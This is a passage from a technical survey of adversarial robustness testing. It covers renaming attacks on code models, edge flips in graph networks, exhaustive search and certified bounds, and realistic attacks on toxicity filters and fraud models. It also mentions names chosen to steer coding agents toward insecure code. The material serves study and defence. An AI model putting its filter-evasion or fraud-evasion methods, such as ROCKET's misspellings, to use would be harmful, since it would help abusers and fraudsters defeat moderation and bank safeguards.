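Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, searched for the most damaging variable name. One of their targets was code2vec, a neural network that predicts a Java function's name from its body. Their attack, DAMP, uses the gradient to pick a variable's new name from the model's vocabulary, much as HotFlip does for letters. It renames the variable throughout, checks the prediction and repeats if necessary. In one example, code2vec recognised a sorting function as "sort" with 98.54% confidence. When DAMP renamed `array` to `ttypes`, the prediction became "contains" with 99.97% confidence.

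Of the functions that code2vec had named correctly, it still named 6.0% correctly under DAMP, compared with 34.1% when the researchers tried the same number of random names. Two graph-based networks scored higher, at 57.99% and 83.55%. However, they had an easier task, filling a blank with one of a few candidate variables, and DAMP could rename only an unrelated variable.

Yefet and colleagues also trained a version of code2vec with every variable name replaced by "unknown". Renaming variables cannot affect this model, so no attack is needed to establish that it is robust to renaming. Its F1 score, which penalises both missing and spurious answers, was 90.4 on unaltered code, compared with 100 for the original model. This comparison exaggerates the drop in performance because it includes only functions that the original model got right.

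A name like `ttypes` would puzzle a colleague reviewing the code, so Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, took substitutes from a language model's predictions and kept those closest to the original name. Their attack, ALERT, changed `buffer` to `queue` where an earlier method had chosen `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Four programmers rated the substitutes on how natural they looked and how well they preserved the original meaning. ALERT's names averaged nearly 4 out of 5, and the earlier method's about 2. ALERT was also tested on CodeBERT, a relative of BERT trained on code, which had to predict whether functions contained security flaws. The attack fooled it on 53.62% of the functions it had originally classified correctly. However, CodeBERT's accuracy before the attack was only 63.76% on this yes-or-no task, so it may have only narrowly favored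 many of its correct answers. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) reported an average success rate of 20.32% for ALERT across its three tasks, and found a trade-off between effectiveness and naturalness.

An attack that preserves a program's behaviour keeps the correct answer the same only if the answer depends on behaviour. This is true of detecting security flaws in a function, but not of identifying who wrote it, which is another of Yang and colleagues' tasks. A programmer's choice of names is real evidence of authorship, and a program whose variables someone else has renamed arguably has a second author.

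### Renaming and recent models

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of small Python functions. They replaced every name with one drawn at random from popular Python projects, favouring common names. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model of December 2025, fell from 99.24% to 75.75% accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 99.24% to 98.37%, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano from 97.20% to 93.88%.

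GPT-5.2's drop in accuracy may have little to do with names. Its accuracy fell to 76.40% when the researchers rearranged the code and to 79.61% when they kept the code and changed the inputs. On the original code and inputs, a prompt that also asked it to track types and errors lowered its accuracy from 99.12% to 76.17%. Perhaps GPT-5.2 had seen the benchmark during training, and any change to the familiar text lowered its score. Spiess and colleagues instead suspect that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed model and that compression made it more robust.

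Tests with random names, like tests with random typing errors, show little about what a deliberate attacker could do. *NameTrap* (2026) reports that, across six coding agents, deliberately chosen names steered the agent towards insecure code in 31.1% of cases, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. *SoK* (2025) found renaming effective against every vulnerability detector it tested.

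### Checking an executable by running it

An executable is a program in the form a computer runs directly. Proving that an edit to one leaves its behavior unchanged is often impractical, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define semantics as preserved when the original and altered programs give the same results on the same test inputs.

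One test on which the two programs give different results is enough to reject the altered one, provided the original gives the same result each time it runs on the same input. Passing every test is weaker evidence that the edit preserved the program's behaviour. If an edit breaks the program on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests have a 37% chance of missing the fault, and 300 have a 5% chance. Random tests are even less likely to reach a function that runs only under rare conditions, so the tests should deliberately cover the behaviour that matters.

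Running an altered program can still show that the attack broke it. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest that an earlier attack on phone apps may have changed what the apps did, which would explain why so many of the altered apps failed. A broken program should count as a failed attack, as should a loan record with the wrong instalment.

When a question about a program concerns a single input, running the program on that input establishes the correct answer. Spiess and colleagues did this for each renamed function.

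### Flipping edges in a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as scientific papers and the citations between them. A graph neural network classifies a node, for instance by topic, using the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Flipping an edge means adding one that is missing or removing one that exists. If $A_{vu}$ is 1 when nodes $v$ and $u$ share an edge and 0 otherwise, an edge-flip budget of $\Delta$ for node $v$ permits every altered graph $A'$ in which only edges at $v$ differ and

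$$\sum_u \lvert A'_{vu}-A_{vu}\rvert\le\Delta.$$

With 1,000 other nodes, a budget of three edge flips allows about 167 million altered graphs. Many nodes in real graphs have only a few edges, so even three flips can replace a node's whole neighbourhood.

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) tested whether such budgets preserve the correct answer. They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes by a known process. A coin toss assigns each node to one of two classes, and the node's features are drawn from a bell curve whose centre depends on its class. Two nodes share an edge with probability $p=0.63\%$ if they belong to the same class and $q=0.15\%$ if they do not. A typical node therefore has about three edges to its own class and fewer than one to the other.

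Because the process is known, the researchers can calculate which class is more probable for a node with given features and edges. When the classes are about equal in size, each edge to a class multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly $p/q=4.2$. Suppose a node's features are uninformative and it has three edges to class A and one to class B. The odds are $4.2^{3-1}$, or about 18 to 1, in favour of A. If an attacker adds three edges to B, the odds become 4.2 to 1 in favour of B. A model that now answers B is choosing the more probable class, but an ordinary robustness test counts the attack as successful.

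The table gives the share of nodes whose most probable class can change within the budget. The degree of a node is its number of edges, and $K$ measures how far apart the features of the two classes are.

| | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy from features alone | 59.0% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 99.3% |
| Budget of 1 edge | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Budget of 2 edges | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 0.7% |
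| Budget of 3 edges | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| Budget of degree + 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 9.1% |

The 99.4% is the share of nodes with at least one altered graph in their perturbation set that changes the correct answer. It is not the share of altered graphs that do so. These sets also contain genuine adversarial examples. Budgets are safest where the features almost determine the class and the edges hardly matter.

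Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust if it keeps its answer after the correct one has changed. They counted the edge changes a model withstood and measured the share that came after the correct answer had changed. With $K=0.5$ and a budget equal to the node's degree, this share was 30.3% for a common graph network under a weak attack and 11.4% under Nettack, a stronger one. Rankings by ordinary robustness agreed with rankings corrected for over-robustness under strong attacks, but could differ considerably under weak ones.

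A model that ignores edges is completely robust to edge flips, just as a code model that ignores names is robust to renaming. The code model loses only a clue, because names do not affect what a program does. In these graphs, however, the edges help determine the correct answer. At $K=0.1$, a model that ignores edges and uses only the features can reach at most 50.8% accuracy, which is little better than chance.

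However, the most probable class is not always the right standard. A fraudster who links to many honest accounts is still a fraudster, even if the new links make honesty look more likely. The calculation wrongly assumes that the attacker's edges came from the same process as the original ones. A model that still identifies the fraudster would therefore count as over-robust in Gosch and colleagues' test, even though a bank would want that behaviour. Their standard is better suited to labels that describe a node's place in the network than to labels for facts that an attacker is trying to hide.

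### Why real graphs rarely allow the same test

Nobody knows the exact process that produced a real citation network. The dataset gives each paper's label in the original graph, but not the correct label after someone rewires the paper's citations. People cannot easily supply that label either, because they cannot take in thousands of connections at a glance as they would a picture.

On Cora-ML, a real citation dataset, Gosch and colleagues found that half the papers with a single edge kept their predicted class through more than ten edge changes. They suspect over-robustness but have no reference classifier to confirm it.

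Researchers use substitutes instead. Some require the altered graph to keep the same degree distribution, but an attacker can meet that condition and still rewire the entire graph by swapping the ends of edges. *AHSG* (2024) limits how much a neural network's internal (latent) representations of the graph may change. That network may make the same mistakes as the target model, as a sentence encoder can with text.

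Knowing what an attacker can do helps narrow the set of permitted changes. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that a real attacker may not be able to rewrite arbitrary edges. An author can add citations in their own paper, for example, but cannot delete them from other people's papers. Such limits make the permitted changes more realistic, but they do not show what the correct label would be.

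### Proof, execution and a known process

| | Renaming in source code | Editing an executable | Flipping edges in a synthetic graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to settle validity | Proof | Running both versions | Calculation from the generating process |
| What it establishes | Same behaviour on every input | Same behaviour on the inputs tried | Which class is now more probable |
| Main weakness | The correct answer may depend on more than behaviour | Untested inputs may behave differently | The result may not hold for real graphs |

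A proof covers every output of the attack, so a tester who allows only safe renaming doesn't need a sample of human judgements to correct the success rate, unless plausibility matters. A tester who relies on execution has to check each successful output separately, and should use tests that the attack did not use during its search.

The nearest equivalent for a real graph is a synthetic one with similar degrees and similarly informative features, where the tester can calculate how often each budget changes the correct answer. Gosch and colleagues matched their edge probabilities to Cora, a citation dataset. If $K=2$ described the real features well, a budget of one edge would put 4.4% of nodes in doubt and a budget of three 28.8%. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how closely the synthetic graph matches the real one, which a tester can check only on properties visible in the real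 graph.

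## Checking whether the search missed successful attacks

A model can score well under attack because the perturbation set contains few damaging changes, or because the search failed to find them. For example, every gradient attack on the five botnet models failed, but a long genetic search broke three of them. A tester can tell the two causes apart by comparing searches under the same constraints, and by checking the search against an exact answer or a proof.

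### Different searches under the same constraints

Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's greedy search with the earlier genetic search on 1,000 short film reviews, once under TextFooler's constraints and once under the stricter ones of TFAdjusted. The table gives success rates against BERT, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Constraints | Greedy search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
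| TextFooler | 91.1% (77) | 95.0% (3,226) |
| TFAdjusted | 10.6% (27) | 12.0% (4,432) |

Switching the search method changes the success rate by 1.4 or 3.9 percentage points, while switching the constraints changes it by more than 80. TextFooler's higher published success rate therefore came from its looser constraints. The greedy search missed at least 4% of the reviews that the genetic search attacked successfully under the loose constraints, and at least 12% under the strict ones. Successful attacks may be harder to find when fewer exist, although the 12% figure is based on a difference of about 14 reviews.

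Yoo and colleagues compared more searches, using substitutes from word vectors, WordNet and HowNet, a database that breaks words into basic units of meaning. The table shows their results for BERT on Yelp reviews with no query limit, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Search | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
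| Words ranked by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Full greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam search, keeping eight texts | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

Full greedy search tries every substitute for every word before each swap, so the number of substitutions it tries grows with the square of the text's length. Ranking the words once at the start makes that number grow only in proportion to the length, but the search can then miss successful attacks. With word vectors, particle swarm search broke 47.2% of the reviews, so the deletion ranking missed at least 29% of the breakable reviews.

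The genetic search beat TextFooler's search in Morris and colleagues' test, but it did poorly here. It beat the eight-text beam search in only one of 15 combinations of model, dataset and source of substitutes, and it used more queries in 11 of them. Although its queries were "unlimited", it ran for at most 20 rounds.

Yoo and colleagues also capped the number of queries per text, at values up to 20,000 for Yelp reviews and 3,000 for short film reviews and sentence pairs. On both kinds of review, the searches that rank words once did best at low caps, but full greedy and beam search overtook them as the cap rose. The genetic and particle swarm searches lagged behind. At the lowest caps, even random order beat the deletion ranking, which uses one query per word before making its first swap. Which search does best depends on the cap, so reporting success at several caps is much more informative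 than reporting a single figure.

On the short film reviews with word vectors, the eight-text beam search, the genetic search and particle swarm all had a success rate of 21.8%, although their average queries ranged from 175 to 2,413. This suggests that few successful attacks were left to find. On the longer Yelp reviews, the same three searches had success rates from 37.6% to 47.2%, so at least two of them missed many successful attacks. Matching rates don't prove that the searches found nearly everything, however, because all three are guided by the model's probability for the correct label. They could all miss a combination of swaps that works only when complete and leaves that probability unchanged until then.

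### Trying every version

When the set of allowed inputs is small enough, a tester can check whether the search missed a successful attack by trying every input. Four words with ten substitutes each give $11^4=14{,}641$ versions, including the original, which take about 15 seconds to test at 1,000 queries a second. Twenty such words give $11^{20}$ versions, or about $7\times10^{20}$, which would take about 21 billion years. If at most two words can be substituted, the same twenty words have only 19,201 versions.

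A tester can use enumeration on a small sample to measure how much an attack misses. The share of breakable inputs that the attack found is

$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{accuracy over all versions}}.$$

The table applies this to the typing-error tests by Huang and colleagues, who allowed up to three errors per sentence.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under HotFlip | Over all versions | Share HotFlip found |
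|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 62% |
| With random typing errors | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 64% |
| Against HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 8% |
| Against the whole set | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 100% |

HotFlip found most of the breakable sentences for the ordinary model but hardly any for the model trained against HotFlip. That training seems to have made the model resistant to the particular changes HotFlip picks, but not to others. A tester should therefore check the search on the model being tested, because a search that works well on one model may miss successful attacks on another.

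Other attacks do much better. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) compares Charmer, the character-level attack, with enumeration of every single-character edit. The accuracies from the two methods were within 0.17 percentage points of each other on all four datasets, even though a news story could have as many as 85,686 edited versions. But a single edit is the easiest case for a greedy search, because the search doesn't have to find a combination of edits. Enumeration took too long to run with two edits.

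Short texts are the easiest to check exhaustively, but they are not representative. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that sentences were longer on average when no single edit changed the model's prediction. For news stories, these sentences averaged 248 characters, compared with 221 for the others. A sample of short texts is therefore more useful for measuring how much the search misses than for estimating the model's robustness, and the search may miss more on longer texts.

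### Solving tree ensembles exactly

For decision trees, a tester can get an exact answer without trying every version. Each tree's tests lead a record to a leaf that holds a number, and the sign of the sum of these numbers gives the label. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) turns the search for the smallest successful change into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve this program.

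The program has three kinds of variable:

- $p_i$ is 1 if the altered record passes test $i$, such as "income below \$40,000", and 0 if not.
- $l_k$ lies between 0 and 1, and the constraints force it to be 1 if the record ends at leaf $k$ and 0 otherwise.
- $b$ appears only when the tester measures distance by the largest change in any one column.

For a record whose original total is negative, the constraints are:

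- Tests on the same column must agree. If their thresholds rise from the first to the last, then $p_1\le p_2\le\dots\le p_K$, because a value below a low threshold is also below a higher one.
- Each tree has one active leaf, so its leaf variables satisfy $\sum_k l_k=1$.
- Leaves must agree with tests. At the top of a tree, $p$ equals the sum of the leaf variables on the "yes" side and one minus the sum on the "no" side. At a lower test, which the record may never reach, $\sum_{\text{yes}} l\le p\le 1-\sum_{\text{no}} l$.
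- The label must change, so $\sum_k v_k l_k\ge 0$ over all the trees, where $v_k$ is the number at leaf $k$.

The objective is to minimize the distance from the original record. For the usual distances, except the largest single change, it has the form $\sum_i w_i p_i + C$.

In an invented example, an applicant earns \$35,000 and has been in their job for one year. One tree gives $-2$ for an income below \$40,000 and $+1$ otherwise. The other gives $+2$ for an income of at least \$50,000. Below that, it gives $-1.5$ for less than three years in the job and $+0.5$ for three or more. The total is $-3.5$, so the model refuses the loan. If \$1,000 of income and one year in the job each count as one unit, the distance is

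$$5(1-p_1)+10(1-p_2)+2(1-p_3),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ stand for incomes below \$40,000 and \$50,000, and $p_3$ for less than three years in the job. Claiming an income of \$40,000 costs 5 and brings the total only to $-0.5$. Claiming \$50,000 costs 15 and brings it to $+3$. The cheapest solution is to claim \$40,000 and three years, which costs 7 and gives $+1.5$. The model is therefore robust for this applicant at any limit below 7, and there is no gap between what an attack finds and what a proof guarantees.

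The search can take a long time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding any record with a positive total is NP-complete, by building an ensemble with one tree for each clause of a logic puzzle. A tree outputs 1 if its clause holds and a large negative number if it does not, so a record has a positive total only if it satisfies every clause and therefore solves the puzzle. Common models are easier to search than this worst case, and Kantchelian and colleagues report acceptable running times. On a handwritten-digit task, tree ensembles were consistently the easiest models to fool, despite competitive accuracy.

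For the loan data, a tester would also need variables for the values themselves, because the program above tracks only which side of each threshold each value falls on. If the interest rate is fixed, the instalment is proportional to the loan amount for each permitted term, so a mixed-integer program can include that rule too.

### Interval bounds for word substitutions

Neural networks are usually too large to solve exactly, but a certificate can still cover every version of an input at once. Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which calculates lower and upper bounds for each number inside the network across those versions.

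Suppose a one-word review says "good", and the attacker may replace it with "fine" or "decent". The word vectors are $(3,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(1,1)$, so the first coordinate lies in $[1,3]$ and the second in $[1,2]$. The model's score is $s=2v_1-v_2+c$, and a positive score means a positive review. For a linear layer with weights $a$, lower limits $\ell$ and upper limits $u$, the output lies within $\mu\pm r$, where

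$$\mu=\tfrac12 a\cdot(\ell+u)+c,\qquad r=\tfrac12|a|\cdot(u-\ell).$$

Here $\mu=2.5+c$ and $r=2.5$, so the score lies in $[c,\,5+c]$. If $c=0.5$, the lower limit is $0.5$, and the model is certainly robust on this review. If $c=-0.5$, the lower limit is $-0.5$ and the certificate fails. But the three words score $4.5$, $1.5$ and $0.5$, so the model is robust here too. The limit of $-0.5$ comes from the point $(1,2)$, which combines the first coordinate of "decent" with the second of "fine" and doesn't correspond to any word.

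The method is fast because it treats each position separately. For twenty words with ten substitutes each, it needs 220 word vectors instead of $7\times10^{20}$ texts. Each layer computes its intervals from the previous layer's and again includes combinations that no text could produce, so the error tends to grow with depth. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals widen exponentially with depth and are too loose to use on BERT.

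Intervals also can't represent a limit on the number of edits, because they let every word change at once. To account for the limit, Huang and colleagues started with the texts that have a single edit. For a limit of three edits, they moved each of those texts three times as far from the original in vector space and took the region between the resulting points. That region contains every text with up to three edits but excludes many points that the intervals would include.

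Jia and colleagues also trained networks to keep the intervals narrow. This made the certificates far more informative, but it reduced clean accuracy on film reviews from 89% to 81% for their convolutional network, which processes text in short sliding windows.

### Random deletion

Randomized smoothing works on networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes a random share of the words from a text, runs the model on the remaining words to get a label, repeats this thousands of times and takes the most common label. The resulting smoothed classifier has a robustness guarantee that follows from a short argument.

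Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ words, and each word has a probability $p$ of deletion. With probability $p^r$, the deletions remove all the replaced words, and what remains is a text that the original could also have produced. Each label's share of the votes can therefore change by at most $1-p^r$. If the leading label has a share of at least $\mu_1$ and the runner-up at most $\mu_2$, the leader stays ahead as long as its lead is more than $2(1-p^r)$. Solving for $r$ gives the certified number of edits:

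$$r=\left\lfloor\log_{p}\frac{2+\mu_2-\mu_1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the same radius covers insertions and deletions. With $p=0.9$ and vote shares of 95% and 5%, the certificate covers five edits. Even with a unanimous vote, it covers only six. Their median radius was six words on a spam dataset and on one of their two datasets of unreliable news, so for at least half of those texts the certificate had reached its maximum and gives no information about a seventh edit. On film reviews, the median was two.

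Because the vote shares come from 4,000 random samples, each certificate holds with 95% confidence. Smoothing reduced clean accuracy from 98.02% to 97.81% on spam and from 93.47% to 88.26% on film reviews. The drop can be larger. In the 2022 causal-intervention study, SAFER, a smoothing method for word substitutions, cut clean accuracy from 96% to 82%. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that runs the original model without the random deletions has no certificate.

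The deletion method comes from *RS-Del* (2023). The later *AdaptDel* varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, since long texts can lose more words and still be recognisable. This increased the median number of versions that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models, and replaces random words with similar ones instead of deleting them.

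### Lipschitz bounds for character edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues limit how much a single edit can affect the model. Let $g(S)$ be the score of the correct label minus the score of a wrong one. If a constant $G$ satisfies

$$|g(S)-g(S')|\le G\cdot d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S')$$

for every pair of texts, where $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is Levenshtein distance, then the correct label stays ahead for at least $\lfloor g(S)/G\rfloor$ edits (barring an exact tie). With a lead of 2.6 and $G=1$, two edits leave a lead of at least 0.6, while a third might reverse it. For several wrong labels, the smallest of these numbers counts.

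They find $G$ by taking the largest factor by which each layer can magnify a difference and multiplying these factors together. Levenshtein distance applies only to characters, so inside the network they use a related distance for lists of vectors. It adds the length of any vector that appears in only one list, and the distance between two vectors when one replaces the other.

An ordinary network's $G$ is far too large for this to work. On short film reviews, one such network had a $G$ of 129.1 and a clean accuracy of 87.2%, and the method certified none of its answers. Dividing each layer's output by that layer's factor keeps $G$ at 1 or below. This raised certified accuracy to 7.2% but lowered clean accuracy to 66.6%, compared with 55.7% for always giving the same answer. The method takes a few milliseconds per text, but it works only for convolutional networks that read single characters,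 not for transformers such as BERT or the tokenizers they use.

### What a wide gap leaves unknown

True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The table gives both figures for two studies. Jia and colleagues used a genetic search to attack their convolutional networks on film reviews, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer to attack their own networks.

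| Model | Permitted changes | Under attack | Certified | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary training | Word swaps | 7.9% | 0.1% | 7.8 |
| Film reviews, random swaps in training | Word swaps | 35.2% | 0.3% | 34.9 |
| Film reviews, trained with interval bounds | Word swaps | 75.0% | 74.2% | 0.8 |
| News topics | One character edit | 62.2% | 38.8% | 23.4 |
| News topics | Two character edits | 46.5% | 13.9% | 32.5 |
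| Fake news | Two character edits | 79.3% | 75.3% | 4.0 |

For the model trained with random swaps, 349 of the 1,000 reviews have neither a successful attack nor a certificate. The model might be robust on all of them or on none. A better attack would lower the upper figure and a tighter certificate would raise the lower one, but the gap does not show whether the attack is too weak or the certificate too loose.

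For news topics with one edit, enumeration gives an exact figure of 62.1%. Charmer's result was therefore almost exactly right, and nearly the whole gap comes from a loose certificate. Interval bounds were even looser on the same models, certifying 29.1%. In the HotFlip example, by contrast, the attack's result was far off. For two edits on news topics, nobody knows how much of the 32.5-point gap comes from a loose certificate and how much from successful attacks that the search missed.

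Networks can sometimes be compared even when the gap is wide. The network trained with interval bounds is certainly more robust to these swaps than the one trained with random swaps, because the low end of its range, 74.2%, is above the high end of the other's, 35.2%. The random-swap network also looks more robust than the ordinary one, but their ranges overlap, so the figures do not prove it.

Computing certificates before running the attack saves time. Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while their genetic attack took more than three hours. An attack cannot succeed on a certified input, so the tester can use all the allowed queries on the rest. A certificate for a large perturbation set also holds for any subset of it, which is useful when people disagree about which perturbations to allow.

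### Signs of a weak search

Many models have no useful certificate, and their perturbation sets are too large to enumerate, so the tester has to look for signs that the search is missing successful attacks. A single run of one attack with one budget will not show these signs.

- The success rate is still rising at the largest budget. A flat curve is more reassuring, though it may only mean that the search is stuck.
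- A simple search beats a complex one under the same constraints. On Yelp reviews with HowNet substitutes, ranking words by deletion broke 91.9% with 364 queries, while the genetic search broke 89.3% with 11,015.
- Random choices do almost as well as the attack's own. With WordNet substitutes, the deletion ranking broke 54.3% of Yelp reviews and random order broke 53.9%, so the ranking was giving the search very little guidance.
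- Measured robust accuracy rises when the tester loosens the limit on changes, as it did for two of the loan models.
- Different attacks, or repeated runs of one attack with different random choices, break different inputs. The tester should count an input as broken if any run breaks it, and keep adding runs until the total stops growing.
- The attack fails on a model trained against it. A different search over the same perturbation set may still succeed, as enumeration did on the model trained against HotFlip.

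## Setting attack strength when the permitted changes are disputed

People can dispute a robustness figure even when the search is perfect, because the figure describes one perturbation set and they disagree about which set is right. The specifications for the comment filter and the loan model included many such choices, including those about visible disguises and the 10% limit on each number. Some of these disputes are about what an attacker would do, and have relevant evidence. When the evidence isn't enough to settle a dispute, a tester can still report results that hold regardless of who is right.

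### Whether altered text has to look natural

Many researchers want altered text to keep its meaning and read as if a person had written it. Morris and colleagues let the constraints vary with the attacker, but Dyrmishi and colleagues, in their 2022 study of training on unrealistic examples, count a text attack as realistic only if it meets all four constraints. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives a practical reason. People and grammar checkers easily spot misspelled words, so misspellings make poor attacks on real systems and are acceptable only for training models to resist them. Dyrmishi and colleagues found some support for this when they ran successful attacks through the grammar checker LanguageTool, which filtered out 87.4% of the misspelled texts from DeepWordBug and 7.3% of the texts from TextFooler.

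Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, take the opposite view for tests of security. Someone who posts abuse wants the message to get past the filter and be understood by readers, and has no reason to hide the edits. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the model, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries above small changes and good grammar. They concede that naturalness still has some value to the attacker, since fluent spam and fake news probably get a better response.

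Chen and colleagues' own attack, ROCKET, imitates what ordinary users do. It adds a few harmless words, such as "peace", to the beginning or end of the message. It then misspells randomly chosen words or splits them with a space or a stray symbol, until the filter passes the message or the attack reaches its limit. Its only feedback is whether the message passes. They ran ROCKET and five published attacks against BERT on ten datasets. The table shows the results for hateful and offensive tweets. The last column gives human judges' ratings of how well altered toxic texts kept their harmful meaning, with 2 as the maximum.

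| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| Particle swarm | 66.9% | 233 | 0.69 |
| DeepWordBug, weaker setting | 56.4% | 21 | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

The four attacks that swap whole words lost more of the meaning than the visible misspellings did, so correct spelling is a poor guarantee that a text has kept its meaning. The comparison puts the word-swapping attacks at some disadvantage, though, because most of them normally use the model's scores to find the important words, and Chen and colleagues gave them only its final decision. That probably lowered their success rates and may also have led them to change more words than necessary. ROCKET also did poorly on some data, succeeding against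 BERT on only 1.1% of one set of spam emails and 6.5% of another.

A stronger attack isn't always a better test, as DeepWordBug's two rows show. The stronger setting raises the success rate by 29 percentage points, but the altered texts keep less of their meaning. If half the rating roughly equals the share of valid texts, the corrected success rate rises only from 41% to 44%, and nearly all the extra successes would be texts that had stopped being abusive.

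The LanguageTool result applies to an attacker who doesn't know the checker is there. Charmer beat a spelling corrector every time once it could choose its edits freely. If a site runs a checker, the tester should include it in the system under attack and still let the attacker misspell words. Banning misspellings from the perturbation set assumes that the checker works, when the test could measure whether it does.

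### Limiting what a change costs

For tabular data, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that imperceptibility is often meaningless. Nobody can say whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is perceptible, but the switch does cost the attacker something. They give each altered record $x'$ a cost $c(x,x')$, which may differ between raising and lowering a value and which adds up over the columns. The attacker also has a gain $g(x)$, the money that a successful attack brings in. The profit, which they call utility, is

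$$u(x')=g(x)-c(x,x').$$

A cost-bounded attacker spends at most a fixed budget $\varepsilon$ on each record. A utility-bounded attacker changes a record only if the profit $g(x)-c(x,x')$ is at least $\tau$, so its budget for that record is $g(x)-\tau$, which grows with the record's value.

One of their datasets contains about 600,000 card payments, and the model has to pick out the fraudulent ones. They assume that an attacker can fake the type of device for \$0.10, register an email address with another provider for \$0.20, and buy a different type of payment card on a darknet market for about \$20. The gain is the amount of the payment. For two fraudulent payments of \$15 and \$200, the sums look like this:

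| Change | Cost | Profit on \$15 | Profit on \$200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | \$0.10 | \$14.90 | \$199.90 |
| Device and email | \$0.30 | \$14.70 | \$199.70 |
| Card | \$20.00 | −\$5.00 | \$180.00 |
| Card and device | \$20.10 | −\$5.10 | \$179.90 |
| All three | \$20.30 | −\$5.30 | \$179.70 |

Suppose the model flags both payments and accepts them only if the card and the device both change. The model is robust on both payments with a fixed budget of \$10 and fails on both with \$30, even though the attack costs \$20.10, which is more than the \$15 payment is worth. An attacker who only wants to break even ($\tau=0$) attacks the \$200 payment and leaves the other alone. Any limit from \$0.30 up to just under \$20 permits the same changes, so a tester who wants \$1 and a critic who wants \$15 are proposing the same test.

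Kireev and colleagues used a greedy attack. For each possible change to a single column, it divides the rise in the model's score for the answer the attacker wants by the price of the change, then makes the change with the highest ratio. The table gives success rates averaged over logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet. The second dataset consists of Twitter accounts, and the attacker buys older accounts, likes and retweets to make a bot look human.

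| Data | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Break-even | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 45.3% (\$10) | 56.6% (\$30) | 56.2% | 68.2% |
| Twitter bots | 80.2% (\$1,000) | 85.4% (\$10,000) | 21.6% | 87.0% |

A tester who gave every Twitter bot a budget of \$1,000 would conclude that the models are almost defenceless, but only about a fifth of the attacks would earn more than they cost. That share depends on how much a bot is worth to the attacker. Kireev and colleagues used the bot's number of followers as the gain, in effect valuing each follower at a dollar, but a government spreading propaganda might pay far more.

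For the card payments, all three changes together cost \$20.30, so a \$30 budget should already permit everything, but removing the limit raised success by another 12 points. The listed prices don't explain this. Perhaps the search counted the cost again each time it tried another card, or perhaps more than one column records the card type.

Against the TabNet payment model, nearly every attack succeeded with a large enough budget, at an average profit of \$125. Attacks on logistic regression succeeded less often, by at least 50 percentage points, but that model classified only 62% of payments correctly even without an attack. On a third dataset, of home loans, average profits ranged from \$400,000 to \$600,000. Those figures count the whole loan as gain, which suits a borrower who plans to disappear but overstates the profit of one who exaggerates a little and then repays.

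The greedy search also finds attacks that are close to the cheapest. Against TabNet, its attacks cost 1.03 times as much on average as those found by an exhaustive search for the lowest cost. Across all the models, the average ratio was 1.8 and the median was exactly 1, but a few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum. On those records, a tester could wrongly conclude that an attack would be unprofitable.

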